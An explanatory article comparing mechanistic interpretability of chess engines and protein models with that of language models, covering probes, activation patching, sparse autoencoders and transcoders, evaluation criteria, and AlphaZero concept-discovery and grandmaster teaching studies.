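# Interpreting chess and protein networks compared with interpreting language models

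## The networks, the methods and the tests of success

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers record the results of a network's intermediate calculations, look for meaning in them, and alter them to see what happens. Most of this work concerns language models, the networks that learn from human text and underlie chatbots. A smaller body of research applies the same methods to networks that never process human text: chess engines, models that process the amino-acid sequences of proteins, and models that predict the three-dimensional shapes those sequences fold into.

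Chess and proteins attracted researchers partly because results there are easier to check. Engineers have written chess programs by hand for decades, so Jenner, Kapur and colleagues knew what kind of reasoning to look for in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Biologists have labelled the working parts of many thousands of proteins, so Simon and Zou could score their findings against those labels in *InterPLM* (2024). McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues had a different reason for studying chess in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). AlphaZero was trained without human games and played at a superhuman level, so it offered a hard test of whether networks form human concepts without being given them.

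### The networks

All of these networks are stacks of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers the layers produce for a given input are the network's activations. Training sets the network's weights, or parameters, by repeatedly adjusting them to bring the output closer to a target. After training, the weights stay the same for every input.

DeepMind's AlphaZero receives a chess position as 119 eight-by-eight grids. Most of the grids mark where one kind of piece stands, now or at one of the seven preceding half-moves, and others record such things as castling rights. AlphaZero is a convolutional network, meaning it slides small filters (three squares by three) across the board, so a square's new values depend on its neighbours. It has twenty blocks of these filters in sequence, and each block outputs 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 activations. The network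 uses the last block's output to compute the policy, which is a probability for every move, and the value, which is the expected result of the game.

Training starts from random weights. The program plays against itself and chooses each move by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations from the current position and uses the policy and the value to decide which ones to explore further. The runs that McGrath and colleagues studied used 800 simulations per move. The search usually picks better moves than the policy would alone, so training adjusts the policy towards the search's move probabilities. It also adjusts the value towards the actual result of the game. The improved network then guides the next round of games.

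Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, is trained the same way. Its policy's target is the share of the search's visits that went to each move (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). But the Leela networks in the studies discussed here have a different architecture, the transformer, which language models also use. A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps a separate list of activations for each token in every layer. Units called attention heads move information between tokens, however far apart they are. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and one of the board's 64 squares in Leela. In *Chessformer* (2026), an architecture compatible with Leela's software, each square enters as twelve numbers, which are all zeros if the square is empty and include a single 1 to mark the piece if it is occupied.

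The layout lets a researcher look up what Leela stores on a particular square, such as h4. The network that Jenner and colleagues examined has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small, an early language model. It computes the score of each move from the final activations on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. The researchers studied the policy network without search, and it still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

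Proteins are chains of amino acids, and biologists write each of the twenty common kinds as a letter. A protein language model treats the letters as tokens. Lin, Akin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic level protein structure with a language model*, trained such networks with up to 15 billion parameters, and the best-known family, ESM-2, starts at 8 million. The training task is filling in blanks. If $M$ is a randomly chosen set of positions to hide in a sequence $x$, then training minimises

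$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})\Big],$$

which is small when the network gives a high probability to the amino acids that really stood there. According to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*, ESM-2 saw roughly 65 million distinct sequences in this way. Its successor ESMC comes in sizes of 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, the announcement of that model, illustrates the task with a sequence that begins MSK_EEL_TG. This is the start of green fluorescent protein, and the missing letters are G and F, for glycine and phenylalanine. Nothing in the training data states what a protein does or what shape it takes.

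*Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how ESMFold outputs a protein's shape. First, ESM-2 turns the sequence into one list of activations per amino acid. A trunk of 48 blocks then refines this sequence track alongside a pairwise track, which holds a list of activations for every pair of amino acids. Finally, a structure module converts both tracks into three-dimensional coordinates. OpenFold (a reimplementation of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2) and Boltz-1 use the same two tracks but also take in alignments of related sequences. All of these folding networks learn from experimentally determined structures.

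A chat model begins as a language model, which learns to predict the next token of human text from the tokens before it. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produces answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Its attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, whereas in Leela and ESM-2 every token can draw on every other.

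### The methods

A probe tests whether a concept can be read from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function of the position that a programmer can write down. For the bishop pair, the function returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They ran AlphaZero on up to 100,000 labelled positions per concept and recorded the activations $z$ of one layer. They then fitted weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w^\top z + b)$ was close to the label, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They scored the probe by its accuracy on positions not used for fitting.

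A probe's high accuracy alone is weak evidence that the network has computed a concept. Everything in the activations comes from the input, so a layer can't add information about the position, but it can put that information into a form that a simple formula can read. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted the same probes to the raw input, to see what the network's computation had contributed. They also fitted probes to predict random numbers instead of the concept, to see how accurate a probe can be when there is no concept to find. They also say that a probe shows only correlation, so the network may hold a concept in readable form without using it.

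Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6; a pawn must capture it, and a rook then mates on h4. The researchers change the position slightly so that a different move is best. They run Leela on both versions, then run the original again while overwriting the activations on a single square in a single layer with those from the altered version. If the knight move loses most of its probability, the original activations on that square were necessary for choosing it. They measure the loss in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, in which a fall of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%. Lu and colleagues use patching to test whether activations are enough to produce a new output. They copy activations from a protein with a beta hairpin, a strand that doubles back alongside itself, into one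 where the same stretch forms a helix, and check whether a hairpin appears.

Ablation is a cruder method, in which researchers remove a component, usually by setting it to zero, and see what stops working. Jenner and colleagues zeroed one attention entry out of about 1.5 million, the one through which the landing square of the present move receives information from the landing square of a later move. A large effect from such a small change is informative, but a small effect is harder to interpret because networks often have other components that do the same work. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that several Leela components in different layers did similar work, so removing any one of them barely changed the output.

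All of this is simplest when one neuron stands for one concept, which is rarely so. Superposition is the storage of more concepts than there are neurons. Take two neurons and three concepts, and give the concepts the directions

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Each neuron responds to more than one concept, but the pair of values is still enough to tell the three concepts apart as long as only one is present at a time. Real networks also have more concepts to represent than neurons. The smallest ESM-2 model has 320 neurons per layer, and Simon and Zou tested it for 433 annotated biological concepts.

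A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, give the usual form of the encoder and the decoder:

$$h = \sigma_s(E x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = D h + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary, and each entry of $h$ records how active one feature is. The sparsity rule $\sigma_s$ keeps most entries at zero. It may be a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, or TopK, which keeps only the $K$ largest entries. Training minimises

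$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second charges for activity; with TopK the second term is unnecessary. Simon and Zou expanded ESM-2's 320 neurons into 10,240 features. The autoencoder that Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* features for the largest ESMC has 16,384, of which 64 are active at a time.

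The two-neuron example shows why this works and where it fails. Let $D$ hold $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, let $E$ be its transpose, and use a ReLU with no constants. For the input $d_1$, the encoder computes $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, the ReLU leaves $(1, 0, 0)$, and the reconstruction is perfect. If the first two concepts occur together, the input is $d_1 + d_2$, the features are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, and the reconstruction is only half the input vector. The method relies on concepts being rare enough that they seldom occur together.

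To name a feature, researchers compare where it is active with where a known label applies. Precision is the share of the feature's activity that falls on the label, recall is the share of the label that the feature covers, and the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, is their harmonic mean. Recall can depend heavily on whether one counts amino acids or whole regions. One of Simon and Zou's features marks just two positions in a type of protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It is never active on anything else in the test set, so its precision is 1, but its recall per amino acid is 0.011 and its F1 score is about 0.02. Simon and Zou count a region as found if the feature marks any part of it, which raises recall to 1.

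A transcoder has the same equations as an autoencoder but a different target. It reads a layer's input and tries to reproduce the layer's output, so its features approximate the layer's computation, whereas an autoencoder's features describe a state produced by earlier computation. Lin and colleagues trained transcoders for Leela. One feature in the first layer is active exactly on squares that hold an enemy knight, and researchers can trace such a feature forward to the later features it affects.

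Steering adds a direction $d$ to a network's activations before the remaining layers run. For a feature with activation $a$, the new activations are $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, a\, d$. Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the feature, so feature ablation is a special case of steering. Simon and Zou steered features that are active on glycines recurring at every third position, as in collagen. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three positions later, and increased the features' activations only on the visible glycine. This raised the predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position.

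### Five tests of success

"Easy to interpret" can mean several things, and researchers do not always say which they have in mind. Five questions separate them.

1. The concept test: does the network represent things that experts already have names for? Probes answer this, and so do F1 scores that take each known concept and look for its best feature.
2. The naming test: of all the features in a dictionary, what share can anyone describe? Here the count starts from the features, and the obscure ones weigh as much as the clear ones.
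3. The intervention test: does changing a feature change the output in the way its name predicts?
4. The completeness test: how much of the network's computation does the explanation reproduce? In the version that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines, the researcher replaces every internal variable outside the explanation with a value drawn from a baseline distribution, then measures how much of the behaviour survives.
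5. The prediction test: does the explanation forecast what the network will do on inputs that played no part in finding it?

The list overlaps with the evaluation scheme in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which also includes whether findings are stable when the random seed or the wording of the input changes. Stability is better treated as a condition on all five answers, since a result that disappears with a new seed doesn't meet any of the tests. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets a high standard from the start, accepting an explanation as valid only if it traces a causal chain inside the model and yields testable predictions. By that standard, a successful probe is at most a clue. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise calls for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

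An explanation can pass the completeness test by reproducing a network's outputs through steps that the network never takes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement on the internal steps explanatory faithfulness. Most completeness scores measure only behavioural faithfulness. The completeness test can also conflict with the naming test, because a stronger sparsity penalty can make features look cleaner while discarding information that the network uses.

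A network can pass one test and fail another. Features from the smallest ESM-2 match a respectable 143 of the 433 database concepts that Simon and Zou tried, but those concepts label less than a fifth of its features. Descriptions written by a language model cover more. Even a feature with an accurate description may be inactive in most of the cases that fit it. One of Lin and colleagues' transcoder features for Leela marks the square that the preferred move starts from, and when it is active the description is right 88% of the time, but it is active on only 1.7% of the squares that fit the description.

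The test results differ most sharply in the work of Sandmann and colleagues, who collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers favour the winning move but its final output is a different move. In these positions, a probe can still recover the later moves of the winning line from the activations, and patching the squares involved still lowers the winning move's log-odds, much as in puzzles that Leela solves. Leela therefore passes the concept and intervention tests, but the obvious forecast, that it will play the winning move its intermediate layers favour, is wrong. Leela solves 23,601 puzzles under the same filters, so the forecast would fail a little more than a quarter of the time across the two sets.

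## Human chess concepts read out of AlphaZero

Researchers had found human concepts inside neural networks before anyone probed AlphaZero. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to recognisable objects, and the activations of certain language models can be used to reconstruct a sentence's grammatical structure. But people had labelled those images and written that text, so the concepts could have come from the training data. McGrath and colleagues wanted a network that could not have acquired human concepts this way. AlphaZero learned from its own games and was not rewarded for playing like a person. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, calls AlphaZero an ideal independent test for this reason.

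The test was imperfect because the network didn't have to learn to tell knights from bishops, which AlphaZero's input already separates. But the input doesn't include king safety or mobility, which are the sort of concepts the researchers looked for.

### Fitting the probes

McGrath and colleagues took 93 of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a strong engine whose programmers wrote its position evaluation by hand. The evaluation combines separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and other features, each of which is a human idea already written as code. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts themselves, including whether the side to move has a pawn pinned to its king and whether it can capture the opposing queen.

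The positions came from 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase, an archive of human play. For concepts with a range of values, such as mobility, the researchers trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of yes and no positions, which left some rarer concepts with as few as 50,363 training positions.

To fit a probe for a concept $c$, they chose the weights $w$ that minimise

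$$\sum_i \big(g_w(z_i) - c_i\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of one layer's activations for position $i$, $c_i$ is the concept's true value there, and $g_w(z_i)$ is the probe's prediction. For concepts with a range of values, the prediction is simply $w^\top z_i + b$, without the function $\sigma$. The second term is the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. Every non-zero weight raises the penalty, so most weights end up at exactly zero and the probe uses only a small share of the activations. A probe on AlphaZero takes 16,384 activations as input, and without the penalty it could fit the training positions partly through coincidences that don't recur in other positions.

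The score for concepts with a range of values is the coefficient of determination,

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \hat{c}_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2},$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{c}$ the concept's average over the test positions. It compares the probe's squared errors with the errors of someone who guesses the average every time. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts the researchers rescaled accuracy in the same spirit: 50% correct counts as 0, and 90% correct as 0.8.

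The control that probes the raw input matters more for some concepts than for others. The difference in pawn count is a plain sum over the input grids, so a probe can find it from the input alone. Whether a king is in check depends on which squares between two pieces are empty, and a weighted sum of the grids captures that poorly. In the control with random labels, the probes scored zero at every layer and every stage of training. McGrath and colleagues also probed AlphaZero with its random starting weights, because spreading the input over thousands of numbers can by itself make a concept easier to read.

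They repeated this for every layer (counting each of the twenty blocks as one layer) and for many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. For each concept, they plotted the probe's score as a surface over layer and training step. They call these what–when–where plots. Two edges of the surface serve as controls, since layer zero is the raw input and step zero is the untrained network. If the surface is low along both edges and high in the interior, the trained network's own computation has made the concept readable.

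### What the probes recovered

McGrath and colleagues report that a probe predicted Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of a position, from AlphaZero's activations with an $r^2$ above 0.75. The probe was most accurate at layer 10, at the end of training. An $r^2$ of 0.75 means that the probe's typical error is half as large as the spread of the scores, so it approximates Stockfish's evaluation well but is far from matching it exactly.

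Many of the plots have a similar shape. Probe scores are low at every depth for roughly the first 32,000 of a million training steps, then climb quickly. After that point in training, scores rise across about the first ten layers and stay level in the later ones.

AlphaZero's play changed in the same period. At the start of training, the four standard replies to White's opening move e4 shared a fifth of the policy's probability, as expected from a network with no preference among the twenty legal replies. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, their share grew to 80%. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between checkpoints before he had seen the other results. The 32,000-step network won all 100 of its games against the 16,000-step network, which he attributed to much better handling of material. In the games between the 32,000-step and 64,000-step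 networks, he thought the main difference was king safety. His assessment, which didn't rely on the probes, puts the growth of basic chess knowledge at about the same time.

Some concepts become harder to read in the late layers. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score was harder to read from the later layers. Its threats score became easier to read at first, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers are selecting a move or computing things that aren't on the list of concepts. They also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks activations into recurring patterns without using labels, but could not explain most of the patterns it found in later layers. So the human concepts describe the first half of AlphaZero much better than the second half, which feeds the outputs.

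The probes also failed on some concepts about pawns. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the network may store the concept in a form that a linear probe's weighted sum cannot extract.

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same network. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) used the closest substitute, a family of open Leela networks with AlphaZero's architecture. They probed 12 checkpoints for eight concepts, including check, mate threats and doubled pawns, and their plots closely resembled the originals. The findings for those concepts aren't peculiar to DeepMind's training run.

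### Hints of look-ahead

One of the custom concepts is whether the opponent could checkmate the side to move in a single move. Detecting this seems to require considering a move that hasn't been played. The probe's accuracy on this concept kept rising through the full depth of the network, while accuracy on most other concepts levelled off halfway. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaZero "arguably" encodes some one-step planning. But a mate threat is also a pattern of attacked squares around a king, which a network could recognise without representing any future move.

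The total-score probe at layer 10 mostly worked, but its errors gave another hint. The researchers looked at the worst 0.05% of its errors on the test set, which is about 15 positions. In 12 of them the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange.

Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen on a defended square. Black is now a queen ahead, which is worth about nine pawns, so a simple count of the pieces gives Black a winning advantage. That advantage disappears when White recaptures on the next move. The misleading count doesn't hurt Stockfish's play, because its search looks deeper whenever an exchange is under way. AlphaZero's search has no such rule and can stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to make some allowance for the recapture when it evaluates the position. If the network's activations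 reflect the position after the recapture, a probe fitted to Stockfish's score will err in White's favour in exactly these positions, as it did.

McGrath and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. They found the pattern by inspecting the largest errors, and errors involving a queen are likely to be the largest whatever their cause, because no other piece changes the score as much. One useful check would be whether the probe makes smaller errors in the same direction when a rook or a knight is about to be captured. A better test would be altering the activations and checking whether the network's move changes. Jenner and colleagues later did this with Leela.

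### From readable to used

McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero passes the concept test for a broad range of concepts. They measured only correlations and didn't intervene on the activations, so there is no result for the intervention test.

Their own data contain a good example of why this matters. In a separate analysis they tried to predict AlphaZero's value, its expected result for the game, from six of Stockfish's scores:

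$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w^\top c + b),$$

where $c$ lists the six scores and $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. Material and space were the first to receive a weight clearly different from zero, after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. The sixth score, imbalance, adjusts the piece count for particular combinations of pieces, and its weight rose slightly and then fell back to about zero. Yet probes can read imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers. They can't read it from the last one. It looks as though the network makes imbalance readable on the way to something else, and someone who had only the early-layer probe would have had no way of telling.

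Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, came closer to testing whether an agent uses the concepts that probes find in it. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. For each concept they probed, they also built positions that test it in play. When the concept is a pattern that helps a player connect, the agent wins only if it makes the moves the pattern calls for. By the end of training, it could win with all of these patterns. It did less well with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and still wasted a move in a quarter of those tests. The probes also detected the dead-cell concept less well.

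The agent's play improved before the probe results did, whereas we would expect the opposite order if readable concepts were the source of good play. Lovering and colleagues think the search finds the right moves first, and the network learns the concept later as training pulls its policy towards the search's choices. They note that they did not check whether failing to represent a concept on a given board leads to a mistake on that board.

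The clearest example of the difference between the concepts a probe can read from a network and the concepts the network uses comes from Maia-2, a transformer that predicts what a human player of a chosen rating would do. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. They probed it for 172 concepts at each of its 11 settings. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and for a typical concept the accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between settings. But Maia-2 chose the best move in 14.4% of the positions at ratings below 1200, and in 89.4% at ratings from 1800 to 1999.

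Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the output layer, which turns activations into moves. The share of best moves in the lowest band rose to 82.8%. The activations therefore already contained the information needed to choose better moves, even when Maia-2 blundered. As the researchers note, this doesn't show how Maia-2 normally weakens its play, because the rating setting acts on earlier layers. Maia-2 also learned from human games, so it can't show which concepts arise without them. But the result does show that a probe can detect a concept with 96% accuracy in a chess network whose moves ignore it.

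### Probes on language models

Language models show a similar gap. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, fitted probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness to two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They traced which sparse features raise a probe's score and which raise the probability of the next token, then removed the features that do only one. Removing the features that fed only the toxicity probe cut Gemma's average toxicity score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing those that fed only the next token changed that token every time but barely moved the toxicity score.

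The results for truthfulness were less clear. The first kind of removal lowered Gemma's truthfulness score from 42 to 30 and changed a quarter of the tokens, but it barely changed Llama's score. Measuring only the next token could also miss a model's use of a concept several words later.

With language, it is also hard to know what a probe has learned. The standard cautionary example is probes that classify statements as true or false. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes and found that they failed in elementary ways, for example on negated statements. A probe that had learned truth would reverse its answer when a statement is negated. These probes may instead have relied on something that correlated with truth in the statements used to fit them.

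Probes for a learner's language proficiency have the same weakness. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that their performance fell by 37.9% on data unlike the data used to fit them, and that they tended to pick up a text's language and topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini perform poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations, both of which are ordinary for a chat model.

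Sometimes a network still contains information that a linear probe can no longer read well. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that predict, before a language model starts its answer, whether the answer will be right. The probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guesswork. Under standard decoding, a small neural network had little or no advantage over a linear probe. When the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B was set to reason at length, a linear probe reached 0.64 and a small neural network 0.76. Linear probes may have failed on AlphaZero's pawn concepts for the same reason.

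Probes for grammar seem to generalize better. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests whether probes fitted on one grammatical phenomenon can detect errors of another kind. When the researchers excluded tests on the phenomenon a probe was fitted on, the share of successful probes fell by an average of only 4.1% or 2.2%, depending on where in the sentence they read the activations. The probes were still more accurate on their own phenomenon, but the models seem to have something close to a general signal of grammaticality that a simple probe can read.

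### Whether AlphaZero was easier to read

AlphaZero's probes had no comparable test. Their training and test positions came from the same archive of human games, so the main results don't show how well they would work on other kinds of chess. Those games differed somewhat from the games AlphaZero had played against itself in training, but not from the probes' training data.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) is the closest chess study to such a trial. Lomasov and colleagues fitted probes to a chess transformer with 270 million parameters, using ordinary positions, for six concepts such as knight outposts and control of the centre. They then tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. The abstract reports a 10–20% loss of accuracy, but the detailed results show smaller falls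 of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. They may be right, but they had only 40 Chess960 positions per concept, and the network plays Chess960 far worse than ordinary chess, so the probes may not account for the whole loss. As in AlphaZero, probe accuracy fell with depth, from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18.

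Even on ordinary chess, the best of these probes reached about 86%, against an average of 96% for Maia-2. The labels may explain part of the difference. Jiao and colleagues computed theirs with code, while Lomasov and colleagues used 1,500 positions that experts had picked to illustrate strategic themes. Whether a position is "about" control of the centre is partly a matter of judgement. The comparison is loose because the networks and the amounts of data also differ, but it suggests that chess probes lose some of their advantage when concepts are as fuzzy as most concepts in language.

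An $r^2$ for Stockfish's score and an AUROC for a language model's success can't be compared on a common scale. Researchers studying AlphaZero clearly had better labels, because a program can compute Stockfish's king-safety score for 100,000 positions without error, and nobody can write such a program for truth or toxicity. Litman points out that a chess model's possible outputs, the legal moves in a position, can also be listed completely, and that a strong engine can judge each one. These advantages make it much easier to find out what a probe has learned, but they come from chess, and a language model that played chess would share them. There is only weak evidence that AlphaZero's activations are themselves easier to interpret than a language model's. Probes of AlphaZero left a quarter of the variance in Stockfish's score unexplained and became less accurate for several concepts in the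 later layers, while language models represent grammaticality in a way that generalizes well to new cases.

A list of human concepts can also only turn up ideas that people already have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* reports a search for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't already have, and an attempt to teach them to four grandmasters.

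## Chess concepts in AlphaZero that were new to grandmasters

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, perhaps partly because it uses ideas that nobody has named. Probes need labels, so they can't find such ideas. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set out to find them and teach them to people. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025. Their usual example of knowledge that only a machine has is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people have yet to understand the general concept behind it.

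Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that must help with a task and should contain nothing irrelevant. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They searched for concepts that motivate a plan, meaning a sequence of moves, whereas McGrath and colleagues had probed for properties of single positions.

### From search tree to concept

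To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers compared two versions of it that were 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 61% of the points. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions' policies favored different moves.

AlphaZero's tree search then supplied the material for each concept. The researchers took the line it preferred in a given position and a line it had rated lower, and recorded one layer's activations after every move of both, $z_t^+$ for the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for the other. They then solved

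$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T .$$

The solution $v$ is a direction along which the preferred line scores at least as high as the other line at every step. Minimizing the L1 norm keeps most of its entries at zero, as in the probes. The all-zero vector also satisfies these inequalities, so a solver needs some minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose the gap has to be 1, and the preferred line's activations exceed the other line's by $(2,\ 0.5)$ after the first move and by $(2,\ -1)$ after the second. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is $v = (0.5,\ 0)$, which gives no weight to the second activation, which doesn't separate the lines consistently.

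Many such vectors fit a single pair of lines, and some are noise, so the researchers added constraints from worse lines that branch off later. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

To choose which layers to search, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. They then computed the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. In layer 19, the last of the main stack, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The raw inputs from AlphaZero's games had a slightly lower rank, 728 against 730, which suggests that the difference in layer 19 doesn't come from more varied positions. The researchers take the higher rank as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones. That reading is generous, because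 an extra direction may not mean anything to a chess player or help anyone win. But the difference gave them a reason to search layer 19 and the policy layer, where AlphaZero's games also had the higher rank.

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position. To filter them, the researchers tried teaching each concept to a weaker network. They collected the concept's prototypes, positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. The weaker network was the latest training checkpoint whose top move matched AlphaZero's on fewer than a fifth of the test positions. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero's move probabilities on some prototypes and counted how often it chose AlphaZero's move on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

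They also taught the same student with random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned far less. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. But students taught with prototypes also improved more on the random positions, so part of the benefit seems to be general. Prototypes may simply be more instructive positions, whatever concept they share.

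The last filter was for novelty. From each collection of games, the researchers extracted the main directions of the activations by singular value decomposition, giving $u_i^h$ for human games and $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's. They then compared how well $k$ directions of each kind could rebuild the concept vector:

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2 .$$

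A positive score means AlphaZero's directions do better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1% and left under 2% of the original candidates. "Novel" here means poorly represented in the activations that human games produce, so a grandmaster might still know an idea that rarely appears in those games. The comparison may also favour AlphaZero, because the vectors came from its games.

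### The grandmaster study

The four players who tested the surviving concepts had each won a world championship title in classical chess, blitz or women's chess. Schut and colleagues gave each player a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and never told them which puzzles shared a concept. The players first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles, counting repeats. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

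| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Their scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a move as "not natural". They also found the positions very complicated, and one who could see the solution still said the idea was hard to spot.

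If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse, the chance of all four improving would have been one in sixteen. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 can't have a standard error much below 0.3. The gain might still be distinguishable from zero, but only if the results for the thirteen concepts count as independent, and they came from only four people. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

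Even if the gain is real, its cause is uncertain. Seeing AlphaZero's lines may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. The researchers raise this possibility but think it less likely in elite players, who look for such moves anyway. They assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, which guards against a deliberate difference in difficulty, but with only four puzzles per concept, one phase could easily have had harder puzzles by chance.

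A control group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped, and the researchers had made this comparison with their student networks. But the study had only four world-class players, too few to form a control group. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), a study of teaching forks and pins to chess learners, included conditions with no explanations and with placebo explanations, so it could separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation. There is also some reason to think that exposure alone teaches people a good deal, since *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites work by Shin and colleagues showing that human Go players improved as they adopted the unconventional moves of superhuman programs.

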